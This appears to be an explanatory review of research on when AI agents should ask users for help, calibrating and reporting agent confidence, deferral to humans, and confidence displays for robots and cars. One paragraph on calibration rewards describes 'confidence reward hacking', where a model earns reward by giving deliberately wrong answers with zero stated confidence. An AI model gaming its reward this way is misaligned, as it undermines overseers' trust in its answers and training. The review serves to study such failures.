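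They also tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that agent. It also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points, but only when it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

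Some agents ask the question that should reduce uncertainty most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools, such as a shop assistant whose database request fails because the customer left something out. But an answer can reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent should do. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. General reasoning ability didn't solve the problem either, as ordinary reasoning agents asked very few questions when their reasoning effort was set above low.

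### Asking when several options remain

The value rule requires someone to put a price on mistakes and interruptions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, instead let the user choose an acceptable failure rate. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that take instructions in everyday language. At each step of a task:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
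2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to the user, who picks one or stops the robot.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They collect a few hundred example situations, label the correct action in each, and record the probability the model gave that action. For a success rate of 85%, they choose a threshold that the correct action reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples. In new situations of the same kind, the correct action should be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time.

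Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.04, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

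The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot asks more questions with a poor model. In a kitchen task, replacing the original language model with GPT-3.5 meant the robot asked a question in 86% of cases instead of 67%, at the same rate of correct plans. The table gives the original model's results on real robots.

| Task | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | How often the robot asked |
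|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

In both tasks, the robot interrupted its user in roughly 2.6 trials for each additional success. With a simpler rule, which kept the most likely options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robot had similar success but asked for help in 72% of sorting steps and 81% of kitchen trials. Some failures were unrelated to asking for help. The guarantee covers only the plan, and in the kitchen the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

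The guarantee also assumes that users always answer correctly. The sorting task used a simulated user who always liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. A real user who is asked a question in most trials might start answering without looking, and careless answers would lower the success rate.

### Fewer questions for the same reliability

KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged, whereas *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to need less help. The training adds a penalty when the correct action and at least one rival action both pass the threshold, and the penalty grows with the strongest rival's probability. The penalty is almost zero when the correct action falls well short of the threshold, so the model learns to favour the correct action before it learns to rule out rivals.

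They tested a small language model that steered a simulated robot around a grid, picking up and moving objects. The last three columns describe the model they trained to need less help.

| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question | Missions with no question | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
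| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

The new training helped most when the target was loose. The table also shows that raising the target from 85% to 96% made the robot ask for help 13 times as often but raised actual success by only two percentage points. A designer who looked only at the guarantee would take up more of the user's time for reliability that the robot mostly had already, though the lower setting still guarantees only 85%.

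In a further 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different grid, the model asked for help in 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, and 98.1% of the missions succeeded. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover new surroundings, so it might not hold after another change. A guarantee can also be useless in practice, since before any training the model met its target by asking at every step.

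Another way to ask the user fewer questions is to consult a second model first. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a method for translating instructions into a formal language, keeps only the options that are plausible under both models and, if more than one remains, asks a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also lists later work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. The distinction matters because users can say which bowl they meant but may not be able to tell the robot how to open a jammed drawer.

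### One person, several agents

Many people now run several software agents at once, so a question worth asking on its own may delay a more important one from another agent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing detail, carry on with other parts of the task, or ask the person they share.

Each failed search makes another less worthwhile. Suppose the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, since the answer can arrive while it works.

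The researchers proved that no fixed rule that treats each agent separately can always be best. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below those of three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that an interruption has the same cost whenever it comes. The second assumption is doubtful, because *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which results depended on when people were interrupted.

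These studies measured results and how many questions the agents asked, but not whether people came to trust the agents more or rely on them differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested with language models in place of human users, and Dong and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per question instead of measuring the effort of answering. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

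### Passing cases to a person

An agent that asks a question usually finishes the job itself. In "learning to defer", the agent hands over the whole decision. Its rule is to pass on a case when

expected loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time < expected loss if the agent decides.

Designers can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which lets the agent specialise in whatever people do badly. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 95% of chest scans correctly but only 70% of skin photographs, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. A small model might reach 85% on both, or 60% on chest scans and 92% on skin photographs. The first model is more accurate alone, at 85% overall against 76%. But if the doctor takes all the chest scans and the model takes all the skin photographs, overall accuracy is 90% with the first model and 93.5% with the second.

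The numbers in this example are invented. To use the method, designers must know how well people do on each kind of case, and people's performance may change once they see only the cases the agent passes to them. The doctor in the example would also stop seeing skin photographs, so nobody would check for the model's mistakes on them.

### Training for the team

Often the agent recommends something in every case, and the user decides when to take over. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, asked how designers should train a classifier for such a user. The user either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *m* points, and solving a case costs *k* points of effort. If the user alone is right with probability *u*, a rational user accepts when the agent's confidence is at least

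*u* − *k*/(1 + *m*).

With *u* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below that level, the agent's accuracy doesn't matter because the user ignores its advice. Each of the two invented models below handles 100 cases.

| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 40 | 60 |
| Other cases | 60, of which 70% are right | 40, of which 50% are right |
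| Accuracy alone | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the user has to solve | 60 | 40 |
| Final decisions that are right | 98 | 97 |
| Points for the team | 66 | 74 |

The less accurate model is the better teammate because it leaves the user 20 fewer cases to solve. The team's decisions are slightly worse, so whether this is a gain depends on how much the designers value saving the user effort.

Bansal and colleagues trained models directly on the team's score and compared them with models trained in the usual way. They measured both an expected score, which gives credit for the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and an actual score, which depends on whether each final decision was right. The table shows the changes for linear models on the four real datasets, with the same values of *u*, *k* and *m*.

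| Prediction | Accuracy | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German loans | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Rearrest | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

The expected score mostly rose, but the actual score fell on every real dataset, with small neural networks as well. On the FICO data, the new model became uncertain about every case, so the user had to solve them all alone and scored 0.50. The ordinary model's actual score was 0.575, so the user lost useful advice under the new training. Both scores rose on an artificial dataset built to show the effect. The researchers also searched exhaustively through simple models with two inputs and found the same mismatch between expected and actual scores, so weak training methods were not the whole cause.

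The experiments therefore support the claim that the most accurate model may not be the best teammate, but they don't show that this training method produces a better teammate in practice, because the user was a formula that always trusted the stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues warn that people who accept every confident recommendation without thinking could be in danger when the agent fails in an unexpected way.

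### When a better agent makes a worse team

With experience, people learn when an agent tends to be wrong, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with paid online workers, who judged whether boxes were defective. A program called Marvin gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, so workers could earn money by learning when to ignore it.

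An update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers' scores improved when the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, but new kinds of mistake brought their scores below those of workers whose program had not changed.

The damage can be large because of how the worker is paid. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 boxes in 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update all 15 mistakes fall among those 80 boxes. Until the worker notices, the same habit brings 65 gains and 15 losses, for a total of 20 cents. That is 94% less than before, even though the program is five percentage points more accurate.

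New mistakes of this kind are common. Bansal and colleagues trained old models on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, for three tasks and two types of model. Every new model performed better overall, but the share of the old model's right answers that the new one also got right ranged from 40% to 76%.

Designers can reduce the problem by adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. A light penalty preserved more of the old model's correct answers with little loss of performance, but a heavy one made the new model noticeably worse. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the penalty to each user's history, and the benefit varied widely between users.

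An update that changes when an agent asks for help could cause similar trouble, although the box experiment didn't test this. Someone used to a robot that asks about every ambiguous instruction may assume it has understood whenever it doesn't ask. If an update makes the robot ask less often, that assumption becomes less reliable, even if the robot makes fewer mistakes overall.

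## Can an agent report its confidence without changing its decisions?

An agent can show the user its confidence without changing its decisions. Engineers can also correct the reported figure afterwards without affecting those decisions. The confidence becomes integral when designers train the agent to state it or let the agent act on it, for example by stopping to ask the user when its confidence is low.

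### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A classifier usually gives each option a probability and picks the option with the highest one. That probability is its confidence, and it is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but often badly overconfident. Late in the training of one image classifier, its error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

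Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities after training. It replaces the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of each option with

*p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> ÷ (the sum of *p*<sub>j</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> over all options),

where *T* is the temperature. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme. The table starts from three probabilities that Mattei and Loureiro (2026) use in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, with invented labels.

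| Temperature | Tram | Bus | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 7% | 22% | 70% |
| 2.7 | 12% | 26% | 62% |

At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and about 0.95, and divides each root by the sum of all three. The classifier answers "van" in every row because raising positive numbers to the same positive power never changes their order.

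Engineers choose *T* using labelled examples that the network did not train on, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting predictions into bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. Temperature scaling reduced this error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. It did not help on a set of news articles where the error was already below 1%.

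More flexible corrections can change which option scores highest. One of them, matrix scaling, mixes the scores of all the options, and it raised the calibration error to 25.5% on the same picture task. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the chosen option. A designer who uses any other linear correction has to measure accuracy again because the correction may be integral.

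Temperature scaling can also make overconfidence worse. If there are few labelled examples and the classifier gets them all right, the best-fitting temperature is close to zero, which pushes every confidence toward 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

The same formula is integral in most chatbots. A language model usually draws its next word at random according to the probabilities it gives, so a higher temperature changes the text the model produces. If the classifier in the table drew its answer this way, it would output "van" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 62% at 2.7.

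### Confidence in a whole plan

A robot needs a different kind of confidence, because its plan has many steps and can succeed or fail to different degrees. Israelsen and colleagues divide a robot's confidence into five factors in a framework they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence:

- **Outcome assessment:** how far the policy's likely results exceed or fall short of what the user will accept.
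- **Solver quality:** how the policy compares with one from a more powerful planner.
- **Model validity:** how well the agent's model of the world matches what it observes.
- **Alignment with the user's intent:** whether the agent has correctly translated the user's wishes into a task.
- **Past performance:** how this agent and similar ones have done on related tasks.

Only the first two have worked-out computations. The others are harder because they concern how people set up the problem. For example, there is no straightforward way to check that a task description includes everything the user cares about.

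The framework's running example is a self-driving doughnut truck that has to make a delivery without being caught by a motorcycle gang. The truck loses 100 points for each time step before it arrives and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. Outcome assessment works as follows:

1. The agent simulates its policy many times on the task and records the total reward of each run.
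2. The user sets the lowest acceptable total. If this is zero, the truck has to arrive within ten steps without being caught.
3. The agent averages the amount by which runs exceed the acceptable total, counting runs that fall short as zero. Call this average *U*.
4. It averages the shortfalls in the same way, counting successful runs as zero. Call this average *L*.
5. It calculates the ratio *r* = *U*/*L* and converts it into a score between −1 and 1:

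score = (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) = (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*).

The full formula also has a parameter, set to 1 here, that controls how steeply the score changes around zero. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* translates the scores into labels: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" from −0.75 to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. The formula printed in that paper covers only half of this range, so the one above is the one to use for reproducing the method.

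In the invented example below, every successful run earns 500 points and every failed run loses 1,000.

| Successful runs | Lowest acceptable total | *U* | *L* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | 485 | 30 | 0.88 | very good |
| 90% | 0 | 450 | 100 | 0.64 | good |
| 90% | 300 | 180 | 130 | 0.16 | fair |
| 70% | 0 | 350 | 300 | 0.08 | fair |

The second and third rows describe the same truck on the same roads, but the user in the third row sets a higher standard. The score therefore measures the margin over that standard, not the chance of success. A truck with the best possible policy can still get a low score if escape is unlikely on its road network.

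A single score can also hide large differences in risk. Suppose one task has a 99% chance of ending 1 point above the standard and a 1% chance of ending 20 points below it. Another has a 5% chance of ending 100 points above and a 95% chance of ending 1 point below. Both score about 0.67, so a supervisor would see "good confidence" for a task that nearly always meets the standard and for one that nearly always misses it. For tasks that either succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a variant that compares only how often runs land above and below the standard, not by how much.

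### Judging the planner

A low outcome assessment score may mean that the task is hard or that the planner ran out of time before it found a good policy. Outcome assessment cannot distinguish these two causes, and solver quality addresses that problem. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, an unfinished policy scored −1 even though the road network offered several escape routes.

To tell the two apart, the agent compares its policy's simulated rewards with those of a slower, "trusted" planner. Running the trusted planner during the mission would lose the time saved by using a fast one, so engineers run it in advance on many sample tasks and train a separate model to predict the average and spread of its rewards on new tasks. For the delivery problem, the researchers used 341 randomly generated road networks. The comparison produces a score from 0 to 2, where 1 means the agent's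 planner does about as well as the trusted one.

On a small network with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked 9 ahead, while those that looked only 1 to 3 ahead did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. A supervisor who had only seen the truck do well on the small network could not know from experience that it would do so much worse on the larger one. The score depends on the choice of trusted planner, and a poor choice would make a weak planner look good.

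### Computing time and wrong models

The computation needed for outcome assessment grows with the number of simulations times the length of each. With 100 simulations of up to 50 steps, the agent must simulate up to 5,000 steps before it can report anything. Solver quality requires running the trusted planner and training a model to predict its results, but engineers can do both before the mission. Neither calculation changes the policy, so engineers can add them to an existing agent.

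The most serious weakness is that the agent tests its policy in its own model of the world. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) states that the work on both factors assumed that the model described the task perfectly and that the agent had understood what the user wanted. Suppose the truck's simulations succeed 90% of the time, as in the second row of the table, but the gang has started to wait in ambush where escape is difficult. If only 40% of real trips now succeed, the score should be −0.5 ("bad"), but the truck would still report 0.64 ("good"). Running more simulations would make the reported score more precise but would not correct it.

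The model validity factor should catch such errors by comparing the model with records of real trips, but a truck on its first delivery has no records. A check during the trip can help once something unexpected has happened, but the supervisor may already have approved the delivery by then.

Designers can test an agent's forecasts afterwards with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − result)²,

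where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better. Forecasting a 90% chance of success costs 0.01 if the trip succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A truck that correctly forecasts its own failures gets a good Brier score even though it delivers few doughnuts, so the score says little about core performance.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but ordinary training does little to make those statements accurate. When engineers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, they typically give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-supported answer.

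Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns 0.40 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45, and stating 70% earns 0.49, the maximum. In general, the best confidence to state is the true chance *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

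Giving the Brier term too much weight can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the reward consisted only of that term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the term's weight were merely doubled, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can arise on practical datasets, and identifies which rewards avoid it.

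Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The training questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets. They also tried a supplemental alternative, a second language model that reads each answer and estimates the chance that it is right. Calibration error is in percentage points.

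| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Ordinary reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and raised it by about two on unfamiliar ones. Even so, a calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is too large for a user to take the stated confidence literally. The second model was almost as well calibrated and did not change the answers, but using it means training and running another large model.

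The results for mathematics are less favourable to the integral method. After training on maths problems, the two methods had the same calibration error on maths (10 points) and almost the same accuracy (72.7% with the calibration reward and 72.9% with the ordinary one). On other subjects, the calibration reward lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration but only 43.8% accuracy on other subjects. Testing it only on maths would not have revealed this loss, because its accuracy there was 72.2%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

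Calibration training is integral because it changes the model's weights and therefore its answers. Two models can each get 62% right while failing on different questions, so similar accuracy does not mean the answers are the same. The confidence figure may still be supplemental, because the model writes it after the answer and a designer could hide it without changing that answer.

Reasoning about uncertainty also takes time. The model trained with the calibration reward wrote an average of 249 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with 92 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. When told to skip its analysis of uncertainty, it wrote 113 tokens and its accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points. The ordinary model's error was 37 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra writing. *RL-ARC* (2026),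 a later training method, uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Acting on a threshold

A designer can make any agent abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. The agent might then ask a person or use another source of information. Guo and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence. The threshold is integral, like a rule that halts a robot at low confidence, even if the displayed confidence figure is supplemental.

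Abstaining reduces errors among the answers the agent gives, but also reduces coverage, the share of cases it answers. Suppose a calibrated agent faces 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence in 500, 85% in 200, 70% in another 200 and 55% in the remaining 100. The last column shows the score for this invented example, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld | Points |
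|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 160 | 16.0% | 0 | 200 |
| 60% | 90% | 115 | 12.8% | 55 | 325 |
| 80% | 70% | 55 | 7.9% | 195 | 425 |
| 90% | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 365 | 375 |

Each increase in the threshold is a worse bargain than the one before. The first avoids 45 errors and withholds 55 right answers, while the last avoids only 30 errors and withholds another 170 right answers. If a wrong answer costs *m* points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds

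*m*/(1 + *m*).

With *m* = 4, that is 80%, which agrees with the table.

This rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose the agent reports 85% confidence in the 200 cases where it is right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, it answers 900 cases instead of 700, its error rate rises from 7.9% to 12.8%, and its score falls from 425 points to 325. If temperature scaling lowered the reported confidence to 70%, the agent would abstain in all 200 cases. When the agent uses a threshold, temperature scaling can therefore change what it does in a fifth of its cases, even though the scaling never changes which option it prefers.

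An agent that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. An agent that reported 84% in all 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right in 840 of them, but a threshold would make it answer either everything or nothing. Damani and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On questions similar to the training set, this happened 50% of the time with the ordinary reward, which is no better than chance, and 69% of the time with the calibration reward. On maths, it happened 67% of the time with the calibration reward and 78% with the separate model, so the separate model would have been the better guide for an agent that abstains on maths problems.

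Temperature scaling cannot supply this missing information. When there are only two options, it does not change the ranking of cases from most to least certain. A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as new data diverged from the training data. An agent in an unfamiliar place may therefore make more mistakes and still be confident enough to pass the threshold.

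## Do confidence displays improve what people do?

A confidence display does not change the agent's decisions, so it can improve a task only by changing what the person who reads it does. In most experiments, people behaved differently when they saw one. Whether their results improved seems to depend on how accurate the display was, whether they had a better option than accepting the agent's decision, and whether they had time to take it.

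### Supervising a robot among craters

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* reports one of the clearer positive results, from an experiment in which a robot's stated confidence appeared above a map. The 155 participants, recruited online, guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive the robot, let it drive itself, or abort the mission. They could see obstacles only near the robot and in areas it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could push the robot into a neighbouring square while it was driving itself.

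Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive the whole way would leave them with 5 points if it arrived and none if it failed, while aborting guaranteed 2. Letting it drive was therefore a better bet than aborting only if its chance of success was above 40%. Participants could also take over for just the dangerous stretch and lose little of their bonus. An accurate estimate of the robot's chance of success could help them choose among these options.

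Participants saw no report in some tasks. In the others, depending on their group, they saw either an informed report, which the robot computed by simulating its policy, or a label picked at random from the five possible ones. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. The good driver always followed its policy, while the poor one followed it half the time and otherwise moved at random.

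Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report, and participants aborted more missions. The paper reports a Cramér's V of 0.22 for this association, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic (19.8 over 904 tasks) gives about 0.15. The robot's driving ability had a stronger association with outcomes, at 0.35. The test compares successes, failures and aborts together, so it doesn't show how many of the avoided failures became successes and how many became aborted missions. It also treats each participant's several tasks as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

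Informed reports hardly changed people's self-reported trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither rise was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). A better driver raised both ratings a great deal.

The reports had a clearer effect on who drove. The researchers measured this with

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) ÷ (all moves).

If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, the figure is 0.5. The figure was significantly lower after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" or "very good" one, so people took over more of the driving when the robot's confidence was low. They still let the robot do some of the driving after poor reports, which the researchers thought might reflect a bias toward using automation.

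### When the report is wrong

Participants tended to follow the reports, accurate or not. A random report was "bad" or "very bad" two times in five, however easy the route was. The researchers plotted the outcomes under random reports but did not test them against the other conditions, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the random reports did.

Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of success on half of the routes and a 20% chance on the rest. Suppose also that participants abort after a "bad" or "very bad" report and otherwise let the robot drive all the way. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the bonus scheme, of the average points they would keep.

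| Report | Easy routes | Hard routes | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the robot always drives) | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| Accurate | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| Random | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.45 |

In this invented example, people who follow random reports do worse than people who see no reports, because they abandon 40% of the easy routes and still send the robot down 60% of the hard ones. A display stuck on "good" would do less harm than random reports, because people would let the robot drive every time and keep 2.75 points, as they would with no display.

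Even the informed reports may have misled some participants. As the paper describes the method, the robot simulated its full policy, so a robot that made half of its moves at random would have based its report on much better driving than it actually did. A report made before departure can also become outdated during a long trip. Conlon and colleagues proposed reassessing during the trip, but they tested this without users.

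### Approving or cancelling a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues summarise a similar experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck. For each map, they authorised or cancelled the delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they authorised a trip that ended in capture, and lost a little if they cancelled. The researchers varied whether supervisors saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality, both or neither.

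Supervisors who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this small increase in trust as a sign that people had adjusted their expectations to a difficult task. It could also be small because the reports barely affected how people felt about the truck.

It is less clear why the second report helped. Outcome assessment already simulates the truck's own policy, good or bad, so a supervisor who can only approve or cancel should need little else. The summary doesn't include the size of the improvement, so the value of either report is hard to judge.

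These supervisors could benefit without being better drivers than the truck, because anyone could cancel a trip that was likely to fail, and cancelling was safe and had little downside. With many decision aids, the only alternative to the agent's answer is the user's own, which may be worse.

### When people and agents make the same mistakes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, received information about a model's prediction, and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the model's. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, phrased as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The cases came in equal numbers from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%,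 and the model was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for participants alone.

Confidence scores made participants more selective about when they relied on the model, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Participants who saw the scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas those who did not see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the model's prediction.

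The researchers' explanation is that the cases with low model confidence were hard for people too. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so anyone who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually replaced it with a worse guess. In the high-confidence bands, people and the model already agreed on most cases, which left few answers to change.

A user who goes by the score alone can do no better than to keep the model's answer in the bands where the model is more accurate and their own answer in the others:

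best joint accuracy = average over the bands of max(model's accuracy, user's accuracy).

The table applies this to three invented users of a model like the one in the experiment.

| Model's confidence and accuracy | User who struggles with the same cases | User who is equally good at all cases | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 65% | 80% |
| 65% | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
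| 85% | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| 95% | 78% | 65% | 80% |
| **User alone** | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| **Best result with the score** | 75% | 77% | 84% |

Without the score, the first two users would do best to accept every prediction the model makes, which gives 75% accuracy, and the expert would do best to ignore the model. The score therefore adds nothing for the user who struggles with the same cases as the model, 2 points for the user who is equally good at all cases, and 4 points for the expert. The first two users are equally accurate alone, so the difference in how much the score helps them comes entirely from which cases they get wrong.

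Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people knowledge that the model lacked. They trained one version of the model without marital status, the most important attribute, and told participants about the omission. This made no significant difference to final accuracy, perhaps because the weaker model was still right 83% of the time on ordinary test data, compared with 84% for the full model.

People also weigh an agent's advice against their confidence in their own answer. In an experiment with explanations reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' odds of adopting conflicting advice were 42% lower for each additional point of confidence in their own answer, a difference that would turn a 50% chance into a 37% chance. If people treat confidence scores the same way, a user who is sure and wrong may ignore even a well-calibrated score.

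### Uncertainty displays in cars

A driver can often handle a situation that an automated car cannot, but needs time to look up and understand the road. This matters most in conditional automation, where the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over when asked. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 drivers in a simulator for a 20-minute motorway trip at 70 miles per hour. Fog came and went while the car drove and the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. One group had a display in the instrument cluster that showed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat, from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The other group did not.

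Near the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane in thick fog, and the car prompted the driver to take control 7 seconds before a collision.

| Average for each group | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

Drivers with the display had a significantly larger safety margin and swerved significantly less sharply, but reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups. The improvements probably came from drivers starting to watch the road before the request. In the 40 seconds before it, when the heartbeat was at its maximum, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the previous 40 seconds, while drivers without it hardly changed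 where they looked. Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only drivers with the display trusted the car less when visibility was poor.

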